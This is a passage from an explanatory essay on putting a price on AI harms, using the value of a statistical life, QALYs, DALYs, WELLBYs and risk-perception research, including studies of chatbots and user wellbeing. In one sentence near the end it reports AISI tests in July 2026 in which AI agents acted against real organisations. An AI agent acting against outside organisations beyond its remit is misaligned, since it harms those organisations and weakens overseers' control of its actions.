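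She tests this on asteroids. By her rough estimate, an asteroid had a 2.4 in a million chance each year of devastating the United States, and NASA's efforts to track and deflect asteroids have halved it. Over ten years that avoids about 4,000 expected American deaths, at a cost of at most $3 billion:

$3 billion / 4,000 ≈ $0.75 million per death

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark for someone who would have 30 years left to live when the danger arrived.

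The comparison shows how little governments have spent, but it is weak evidence of how much people care. Someone who buys a cheap smoke alarm has not shown that they put a low value on their life. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that each further dollar would have reduced the asteroid risk as much as the earlier ones, so a government that valued lives more would have spent more. She acknowledges that if returns diminish, the implied value is higher. She also cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

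Her other objection is that countries may leave others to pay for prevention. Preventing extinction protects everyone, whereas a country that develops a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people the United States would protect live elsewhere, and other governments have a reason to wait for it to act. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. The problem could be worse for AI, because if one country holds back, its rivals may take more risks to get ahead.

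Jones described a similar problem among companies in his January 2026 interview. Each AI laboratory may reason that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, so it may as well keep competing. He suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. A high VSL can justify such a tax, but it does not make any one company or country willing to bear the cost alone.

### Why the price does not extend to large risks

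Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because few people have $10 million. *Valuing Life*, a textbook chapter, adds that certain death is a different kind of event from a small risk. Most people think it is acceptable to choose a small car over a safer large one, but they do not think suicide is acceptable.

Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over the rest of their life, and their satisfaction from wealth w is w^0.2 if they live and zero if they die. Their VSL for tiny risks is $10 million. They would pay at most w(1 − (1 − p)⁵) to avoid a risk p of death, and would demand at least w((1 − p)⁻⁵ − 1) to accept the same risk.

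| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.82 million | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.9 million | $62 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $2 million | no amount is enough |

Multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life still works for one person at 1%, the size of Jones's baseline risk. At 50%, Irving's estimate for AI, the result is more than a person would pay to avoid the risk and far less than they would demand to accept it. Even at 1%, one person can borrow $100,000 against future earnings, but if everybody in a country pays at once, the workers and materials have to be diverted from that year's other production.

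For large risks, the answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses value to people, and their choices about small risks are a poor guide to that. In earlier work that his slides summarise, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI otherwise raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer was 33% with one common assumption about the value of extra consumption, and 2% or less with others. If AI also halved death rates from disease, the answer was about 25% even with a cautious assumption.

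The VSL of an expected death is also the same whether the risk comes from one large accident or many small ones. Factories A and B each have one expected death a year, so each causes $10 million of expected harm a year. Anyone who is averse to catastrophes has to add a separate term for that aversion.

### Totals with no natural limit

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put the cost of human extinction as high as $336 quadrillion, or nearly 3,000 years of the world's present output. This can't be the amount people would pay to avoid extinction, because the world as a whole has no outside lender to borrow it from.

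When considering whether a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, Posner also used a deliberately low figure of $600 trillion, which is 560 times smaller. If the chance were 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost would be $60 million a year with the lower figure and $33.6 billion with the higher one. A physics experiment might be worth $60 million a year, but hardly any would be worth $33.6 billion. The decision would depend on the dollar value given to extinction, which no wage study or survey has measured.

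Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found a deeper problem in 2009, in a paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns disasters whose probability falls more slowly than their harm rises. Suppose that people who have a tenth as much to live on value an extra dollar 100 times as much. The table shows what a guaranteed dollar in the future is worth today, if each disaster is ten times rarer than the one before:

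| Consumption after the disaster | Probability | Value of an extra dollar then | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of today's | 1 in 100 | $100 | $1 |
| a hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| a thousandth | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |

The three rows add up to $111, and a fourth would bring the total to $1,111. The rarest disasters contribute the most, and the total grows without limit as more rows are added. If each disaster were 1,000 times rarer than the one before, the rows would come to $1, 10 cents and 1 cent, and the total would stay below $1.12 however many rows were added.

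Weitzman argued that the first pattern is the natural one when people have little experience of a danger, because a short record can't rule out outcomes much worse than any in it. By this reasoning, society should give up almost everything it has to be slightly safer. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this follows only if an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. No society behaves as if that were true, since it would have to spend almost all its income on preventing asteroid impacts and every other conceivable catastrophe.

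An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a floor on how bad things can get, but the answer then depends on the floor. Stopping after the first row of the table gives $1, and stopping after the third gives $111. Weitzman suggested basing the floor on something like a VSL for civilisation. Jones's model also needs a limit, and caps the loss at about 180 years of consumption per person. That cap equals the ordinary $10 million VSL, which economists derive largely from the extra pay of workers who face yearly risks of around 1 in 10,000.

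## Measuring harm that is widespread but not fatal

Under the VSL, the harm in the quality-of-life case is worth zero because nobody dies. Many medical treatments relieve pain or depression without saving a life, so health services measure their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer time in poorer health. A related unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Another, the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year.

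### Giving an illness a weight

To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the time someone spends in a state of health by a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make eight QALYs.

Researchers get the weights by asking people to make imaginary choices. In the time trade-off, you imagine having ten years to live with a certain illness and say how many of them you would give up to spend the rest in full health. If you would give up at most two, eight healthy years are worth ten ill ones to you, and the weight is 8/10 = 0.8. In the standard gamble, you choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that cures you with probability p and otherwise kills you at once. If the two options seem equally good to you when p is 0.9, the weight is 0.9. The standard gamble usually gives higher weights, because many people are reluctant to gamble with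 their lives.

Doing this for every patient would take far too long, so most British studies use a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D. It asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three answers to each question, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states of health. The newer one has five answers and 3,125 states. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used time trade-off interviews to value 102 of those states and a statistical model to estimate the rest.

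Take a woman with mild depression who has some trouble doing her job. On the older British scale, she loses 0.081 for being in less than full health, 0.036 for some problems with usual activities and 0.071 for moderate anxiety or depression:

1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.071 = 0.812

She loses 0.188 QALYs over a year in this state. The worst state on the scale scores −0.594, because people judged it worse than being dead.

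DALY weights run the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for death:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years of illness × weight)

The weights also come from a different question. Since 2010, the Global Burden of Disease study has described pairs of imaginary people to members of the public in several countries and asked which is healthier. Its weight for mild depression is 0.145.

WELLBYs use the woman's own rating of her life. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, and researchers compare the answers of people who are otherwise similar. Suppose she answers 6 and would have answered 7 without the depression.

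| Unit | Who judges the loss | Loss from one year of mild depression |
|---|---|---|
| QALY | members of the public, imagining the illness | 0.188 |
| DALY | members of the public, comparing two people's health | 0.145 |
| WELLBY | the person who is ill | 1 (invented) |

The QALY and DALY figures differ by about 30% even though both scales run between full health and death.

### From kidney patients to government budgets

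In 1968 the American economist Herbert Klarman and his colleagues compared kidney transplants with dialysis. They valued a year with a transplant at a quarter more than a year on dialysis, because transplant patients had a better quality of life. George Torrance and others in Canada developed the time trade-off in the early 1970s. By 1977 Milton Weinstein and William Stason were recommending that American doctors use the cost per QALY to compare treatments.

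The QALY gained the most influence in Britain. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which began work in 1999, recommends which medicines the health service in England should pay for. NICE divides a medicine's extra cost by the QALYs it adds, so a drug that costs £6,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.2 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY.

For a long time NICE's standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 it announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000, its first formal increase since it was founded (*NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2025). The new limit took effect in April 2026, and NICE expects it to allow three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. For the most severe conditions NICE multiplies the QALYs by up to 1.7, which raises the most it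 will normally pay to £59,500 per QALY. For some very rare diseases the limit is £100,000 to £300,000.

The limit is a decision about spending more than a measurement of what health is worth, and NICE says the level is for the government to decide. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service produced an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. If that is right, paying £30,000 for one QALY uses money that would have produced more than two QALYs for other patients. When the government assesses policies outside the health service, it uses £60,000 per QALY in 2014 prices, a figure derived from surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

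Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and their colleagues in international health devised the DALY because death statistics barely reflected illnesses that rarely kill. The DALY counts both death and illness, and the World Bank published the first results in 1993. The researchers' study of the world in 1990 ranked depression fourth among all causes of lost healthy life. Early versions gave more weight to a year lived in young adulthood than to one in childhood or old age, but the researchers dropped this weighting in 2010 after years of criticism.

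WELLBYs are the newest of these units in government use. British statisticians added the life satisfaction question behind them to a large national survey in 2011. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) set the value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury's economists used two methods to reach this figure.

One starts from the QALY, which was worth £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the economists assumed that a rating of 1 was as bad as being dead. One QALY is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 WELLBYs:

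£70,158 / 7 ≈ £10,000

The assumption about death is uncertain. In a small survey the Treasury cites, people put the level of life satisfaction equivalent to being dead at about 2, which would raise the result to £11,700. The other method uses the effect of income on life satisfaction. Each 1% rise in income adds about 0.0196 points, so for someone on average earnings of £30,673, small gains in satisfaction are worth £30,673 / 1.96 ≈ £16,000 per point. The £13,000 figure is the midpoint between this and the first method's £10,000.

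HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current manual for assessing public spending, keeps both units. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), a guide from the consultancy State of Life, puts the WELLBY at £15,300 after adjusting for inflation since 2019.

### The disability objection

Suppose two people need the same operation, which would give each of them ten more years. One would live those years in full health, while the other uses a wheelchair, and the public's answers give her state a weight of 0.8. The operation produces ten QALYs for the first person and eight for the second, so a health service with a fixed price per QALY would pay 20% less to save her. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because a person who already has a disability is then given lower priority for treatment. Disability groups add that most of the people whose answers set the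 weights are not disabled and tend to imagine disability as worse than disabled people find it.

American lawmakers and regulators have largely accepted the objection. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for poor patients, partly because the ranking drew on public attitudes to disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A 2024 federal rule forbids health providers that receive federal money from limiting care based on a measure that places a lower value on extending a disabled person's life. These laws concern health care and were not written with harm from AI products in mind.

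One reply is to count every added year of life equally, whoever lives it. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research organisation, publishes such a figure next to its QALY results. But if a drug extends life and also relieves a disability, this figure doesn't count the relief during the added years. Defenders of the QALY also point out that a unit without quality-of-life weights would give no value to a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a painkiller.

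Changing the weights can't fully satisfy both sides. NICE's consultation document *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (April 2026) recommends replacing the old weights, which date from interviews in the early 1990s, with those of Rowen and colleagues. The new weights place almost every state of poor health closer to full health. Extending the life of someone in poor health therefore counts for more, as disability groups want, but improving that person's health counts for less. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments will look like worse value.

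The objection is strong when an official uses QALYs to decide whose life to save, but much weaker when an analyst only wants to measure how much worse a product has made its users' lives. If the product also killed people, the analyst could count every year of life lost at full weight, so that a disabled victim's lost years count as much as anyone else's.

### Calculating the quality-of-life case

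If a 2% loss of quality of life means a drop of 0.02 in the QALY weight, the total is:

1,000,000 users × 0.02 × 0.5 years = 10,000 QALYs

Each user loses 0.01 QALYs, or about three and a half days of healthy life. Under the Treasury's conversion, the loss is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 points of life satisfaction per user, or 70,000 WELLBYs across all users.

| Price used | Value of the harm |
|---|---|
| NICE's standard limit | £250 million to £350 million |
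| Treasury value of a QALY, 2019 prices | £702 million |
| Treasury value of a WELLBY, 2019 prices | £910 million |

The harm itself is much less certain than the price. The next table gives the number of QALYs lost in six months if only some users are harmed, or if the harm to each is smaller or larger:

| Share of the million users harmed | Loss of 0.005 each | Loss of 0.02 each | Loss of 0.1 each |
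|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| 10% | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The largest total is 2,000 times the smallest, and few of these combinations would look absurd to someone who had no data.

A loss as small as 0.02 is also hard to observe in one person. On the older EQ-5D scale, the mildest possible problem lowers the score from 1 to 0.883, so a healthy user who feels slightly worse reports either no loss or a loss of at least 0.117. An average loss of 0.02 could mean that about 17% of users lost 0.117 and the rest lost nothing. The total would still be 10,000 QALYs, but the harm would fall on about 170,000 people, whom the company would need to find and protect, instead of slightly affecting everybody.

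The size of the harm in QALYs also depends on which weights are used. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new weights and changed nothing else in the models. For non-cancer treatments that improved life without extending it, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5% on average. If the estimate of the AI harm fell in the same proportion, 10,000 QALYs would become 6,250.

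The measured harm might not shrink much under the new weights. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the British health economics institute OHE, explains that anxiety and depression, the problems a chatbot seems most likely to cause, now count for more relative to the other four areas. But the new weights also put mild and moderate states closer together, and most affected users would be in those states.

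The extinction case has 80 million expected deaths. At an average of 30 healthy years lost per death, that is a loss of 2.4 billion QALYs, 240,000 times the loss in the quality-of-life case.

### Evidence on chatbots and wellbeing

To replace the invented inputs, an analyst needs to know how many users are worse off, by how much, for how long, and how they would have felt without the product. Company data mainly help estimate how many users are in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

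ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The chatbot may have made some of them worse and helped others, and a count of distressed users doesn't show how many were in each group.

Randomised experiments can show whether chatbots cause harm if they have a suitable comparison group. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have different types of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may have wanted to talk more. Everyone in the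 experiment used a chatbot, so it can compare types of use but can't establish whether chatbots make people lonelier overall.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) did use a control group. They had people in Britain discuss a personal problem with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most later said they had followed its advice, but a few weeks afterwards the researchers found no lasting difference in wellbeing from the control group. The study tested only one short conversation, so it is weak evidence about what months of daily use might do.

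Some products help the people they are designed for. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale after four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and the people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so the benefit from an ordinary chatbot could be much smaller.

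In a QALY total, gains for some users can nearly cancel out losses for others. Suppose that for six months, quality of life rises by 0.005 for 90% of a million users and falls by 0.05 for the other 10%. The gains come to 2,250 QALYs and the losses to 2,500. Reporting only the net loss of 250 QALYs would hide the 100,000 people who were each much worse off.

Research on social media offers better designs. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks and found that their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. If life satisfaction rose by the same fraction, and one standard deviation is 2 points, each person gained 0.18 points for four weeks:

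0.18 × 4/52 ≈ 0.014 WELLBYs, worth about £180

The typical user had wanted about $100 to stay off Facebook for those four weeks, even though, by this measure, using it made people slightly less happy. The WELLBY figure could be too high, because participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided that problem because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times, which let them compare students who already had it with students who did not yet. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations at colleges that got Facebook. An AI company could allow a similar comparison by releasing a new feature to randomly chosen regions first. Chatbots in general can no longer be studied this way, since almost anyone who wants one can already use one.

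HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments like these, and almost none in very small trials of minor changes. Size is a real obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.14 points in life satisfaction, the amount in the quality-of-life case, a simple trial would need about:

16 × (2 / 0.14)² ≈ 3,300 people in each group

Fang and colleagues split 981 people into nine groups. A trial of that size could easily detect no harm even if the product's users were losing 10,000 QALYs in total.

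Once researchers have a reliable estimate of an effect, putting a price on it is routine. In *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (2018), Britain's Home Office values the emotional harm to victims by multiplying the chance of each type of distress by the loss in quality of life, its duration and the price of a QALY. Matthew Browne and colleagues (2016) used similar quality-of-life weights to measure harm from gambling in Victoria, Australia. They attributed about 85% of the total harm to gamblers with low or moderate problems, because these people far outnumbered those with severe ones. The study assumed that low-risk gamblers lost 0.13 of their quality of life, and critics doubted the loss was nearly that large. An estimate for AI would be open to the same doubt, because a small error in the weight for mild harm would be multiplied by the largest group of users.

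### Harms that the units miss or distort

The EQ-5D has no question about loneliness. If a companion chatbot gradually replaced someone's friends without making them anxious, depressed or less able to do things, the loss would be zero in QALYs but could be large in WELLBYs. The Treasury's guidance cites a life satisfaction gap of 0.7 points between moderate and mild loneliness, worth £9,100 a year, though it warns that the causal link is unclear.

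Losing a job also lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, not counting the effect of the lost income. If AI put 100,000 people out of work for a year, the loss would be 46,000 WELLBYs, or about £600 million. The loss would show up in QALYs only if unemployment damaged their health.

Neither unit measures unfairness. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects 1,000 qualified women and gives their jobs to 1,000 equally qualified men who would otherwise have been unemployed. The women lose 460 WELLBYs and the men gain 460, for a net change of zero. Under the Green Book, officials should report separately who gains and who loses, and they can give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. A pound for a group with half the median income counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for a group with the median income. But this weighting makes no difference if the women and men have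 the same income. A regulator could instead set a separate, stricter limit for the group at risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rules that do this for oil and gas sites near schools and hospitals.

A survey may not detect a loss of privacy, because someone whose private conversations with a chatbot have been sold without their knowledge will rate their life the same as before. False information can even raise satisfaction if it is comforting. Damage to an election is also hard to measure because it affects the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. Part of the harm is to people's right to choose their government, which voters can lose without feeling any worse.

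People also get used to losses. Suppose a translator whose work AI has taken over is miserable for a year and then content in a duller job. The WELLBY loss ends when her satisfaction recovers. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting hardship may learn to be content with little, so their satisfaction understates what they have lost. QALY weights tend to overstate losses, because healthy people who imagine an illness often forget that they would adapt to it. An analyst with both figures can use the gap between them as a rough measure of how much the answer depends on adaptation.

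### Whether many small losses can outweigh deaths

The Health and Safety Executive puts the loss from an accidental death at about 35 years of life. If those years would have been healthy, 10,000 QALYs equal about 286 such deaths. An official who minimised lost QALYs would therefore let 285 people die to prevent a million users from each losing the equivalent of about three and a half days of healthy life.

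Oregon ran into this problem in 1990, when officials first ranked treatments by cost and benefit. Their draft list put capping a tooth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The arithmetic was not obviously wrong, since the money for one surgery would have capped many teeth. But few people thought the result was right, and the officials rewrote the list.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained the reaction with a story about a man trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are, because each viewer has only a small complaint and nobody experiences the total of their disappointment. On this view, a loss of 10,000 QALYs spread over a million users is a million small losses, none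 comparable to a death.

There are two good arguments that enough small losses can be worse than one death. The first goes in steps. Most people would rather one person lost 40 years of life than 1,000 people lost 30 years each. They would probably also rather 1,000 people lost 30 years each than a million people lost 20. If the same preference holds at every step down to a single day, and if "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then enough people losing a day each is worse than one death. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to identify a step that fails or deny that "worse than" carries over.

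The philosopher Alastair Norcross makes the other argument, that we already accept deaths for convenience. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but most people don't want one because it would make millions of journeys slower. Scanlon's supporters can reply that each driver gets the benefit and shares the risk, so nobody is sacrificed for the others. This reply is fair, and we can turn it into a test for AI. Spread over the million users, 286 deaths come to 286 micromorts each, about the risk of 36 parachute jumps. The test is whether a user would accept that risk to avoid losing 2% of their quality of life for six months. Anyone who would refuse should think the QALY total exaggerates the harm compared with deaths. The test works only if the people who might die are the people who use the product.

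Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, take a middle position, that small losses can add up to outweigh somewhat larger ones, but a headache is too trivial to count against a life at all. This fits most people's reactions to both Oregon and the television station. But it is hard to decide where to draw the line, and two losses on either side of it may be almost identical.

If AI reduced everyone's quality of life by 2% for 30 years, the loss would be 8 billion × 0.02 × 30 = 4.8 billion QALYs, twice the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction. If we simply add up the losses, the 2% reduction is the more urgent problem, at least if future generations don't count. On Scanlon's view it is less urgent, because each person has a much stronger complaint about being killed, though his followers disagree about how to treat a 1% chance of being killed.

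A regulator who sides with Scanlon still can't dismiss small losses by judging each product separately. Someone who uses 25 products that each take away 2% of their quality of life has lost about half of it, and that loss falls entirely on one person.

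## Checking whether the public accepts risk counted in deaths

Most of the units so far don't account for whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate from accident records how much this matters, and psychologists later asked people directly.

### Chosen and imposed dangers

Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefit and danger by trial and error. If so, accident statistics show what people have accepted. He plotted deaths per hour of exposure against yearly benefit in dollars per person, with one line for activities people choose, such as skiing and smoking, and another for dangers imposed on them. He suggested that people accept chosen risks about 1,000 times greater than imposed ones, and that the acceptable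 risk R rises with roughly the cube of the benefit B:

R = kB³

An activity with twice the benefit could therefore be eight times as deadly and still be accepted. Starr also thought people judge other risks by comparing them with the death rate from disease.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data. For chosen activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, not Starr's 3. The imposed group had only four points: cars, commercial flights, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. The lines for the two groups have such different slopes that they cross, so no single factor can describe the gap between them. Cars and flights also fit poorly in the imposed group, since most people choose to drive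 or fly.

The benefit figures were just as unreliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, based on the national income that would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry and got at most $100. Under the cube rule, a benefit ten times smaller justifies a risk 1,000 times smaller, so the choice of benefit measure alone could close the entire gap between electricity and the voluntary activities.

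Old records also don't show what people knew about the risks at the time. Someone who took up smoking in 1940, for example, did not knowingly accept a risk of lung cancer. Otway and Cohen still thought that control and the chance to avoid a danger matter to people, but they considered any numerical ratio from these data speculative.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey of 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or their spouses. The participants thought most of the 30 activities and technologies listed should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society has accepted existing risks. But they would tolerate more danger from chosen activities than from imposed ones with the same benefit, so Starr was right about which kind of risk people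 accept more readily.

They also rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people choose it
- how soon it kills
- how well the people exposed understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far people can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

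Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain this. With two of them, dread D and unfamiliarity U, the rating of a hazard on scale j is:

rating = aⱼD + bⱼU + a remainder

If D and U are independent and everything is in standard units, the predicted correlation between scales j and k is aⱼaₖ + bⱼbₖ. For example, if lack of control has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and catastrophic potential has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their predicted correlation is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. The researcher chooses the weights that best reproduce all the correlations, then names each factor based on the scales with large weights on it.

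Slovic published a version in 1987 that drew on a longer list of hazards. In it, dread combines lack of control, fatal consequences, possible catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. Nuclear power scored very high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

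The same researchers asked 40 League members, 30 students and 15 professional risk assessors to rank the 30 hazards from most to least risky:

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year, while the public's followed it only loosely. Overestimating nuclear power's deaths in an average year doesn't explain the difference, because the League members' typical estimate was 20 and the students' was 27, both below the technical estimate of 100. But both groups expected a particularly bad year to be about 100 times worse, a far larger multiple than for most other hazards. The disagreement was therefore partly about how bad an accident could be, which is a question of fact, and partly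 about what to count when measuring risk.

These samples were small and unrepresentative, but Americans ranked the hazards in almost the same order nearly 40 years later. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made a better objection, that the two factors explain most of the differences between hazards when researchers average everyone's answers, but much less of why one person is more worried than another. The factors can also change with what is being rated. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine ratings to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

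### What an accident reveals

Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the harm an accident does also depends on what people learn from it. A small accident in a poorly understood technology can change what people expect from every similar plant, while a train crash that kills many people may change little because people already know roughly how often trains crash.

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a type of reactor damages its core once in 20,000 reactor-years, and gives a 10% chance that the true frequency is once in 1,000. Her expected frequency is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145 per million reactor-years. Then a core melts. This was 20 times likelier under the higher frequency, so her confidence in that frequency rises to:

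(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 69%

Her expected frequency is now about 705 per million, almost five times what it was, even if nobody died.

The standard example is the accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The plant's owner came close to bankruptcy, regulators ordered expensive changes at other reactors, and opposition to nuclear power grew. A count of deaths would put the harm from the accident near zero, and so would any criterion line, whatever its slope, because it starts from the number of deaths.

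Analysts can easily blame the Three Mile Island accident for too much. Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991) dates the end of new American reactor orders to 1974, five years before the accident, although utilities placed a few more and cancelled them. Analysts can also count the same cost twice. If the other reactors really were more dangerous than people had thought, they needed the repairs anyway, and the accident only revealed this. An analyst should attribute to the accident the direct damage and whatever people spent or gave up because they overreacted. Separating overreaction from justified spending is difficult, and nobody has a standard method.

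The AISI tests in July 2026, in which agents acted against real organisations but did no known harm, fit this argument well. The damage in deaths or dollars was tiny, but the tests gave reason to expect more such behaviour from similar agents.

### Where people place AI

Few studies have rated AI on the full set of scales. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) sorted people into four groups by their ratings of dread and unknown risk, and all four groups saw AI as the least familiar and most uncertain of the digital hazards in the survey. This is surprising for a technology that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Respondents may have had something other than chatbots in mind, or they may have used chatbots often and still felt that nobody understood the consequences.

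Opinion polls measure how worried people are, but not why. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11*, from 2025, 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing workers, not far below the 53.7% who feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons. But when it came to extinction, Rethink Priorities (2024) found that the public worried much less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

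People's answers depend on which harm the question describes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study measured willingness to act, so it doesn't show that people consider extinction unlikely. In experiments described by the University of Zurich (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as concerned about its present harms.

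Experts and the public also disagree about AI risk, though in a different way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts on 18 scenarios, and the voters thought the harms were more likely. They were especially worried about deliberate misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 AI researchers, and the researchers saw lower risks and greater benefits. But a high risk rating may partly express dislike. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that people who consider a technology dangerous commonly see less benefit in it too.

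Many AI experts are worried about AI, even though these comparisons make it look like nuclear power in the 1970s, with a frightened public and calm experts. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% in 2023 and 10% in the answers collected in December 2024.

AI experts also seem to consider more than severity when choosing their top concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns of 272 experts, but twentieth out of 24 risks by severity. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because the experts rated severity only within their own fields. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three concerns of only 26.8% of the experts.

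Survey questions should cover each AI hazard separately. A chatbot that someone opens every day is familiar and chosen, and the user can stop. Loss of control over an advanced system is unfamiliar, and nobody outside a few companies has any say in it, so an average rating for "AI" describes neither. Some present harms are not chosen either. A translator who loses her job to AI may never have used it, and someone who freely starts using a companion chatbot has not agreed to become lonelier if nobody warned him. The questions should therefore name the danger, such as job loss or loneliness, as well as the product.

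### Whether officials should follow public fear

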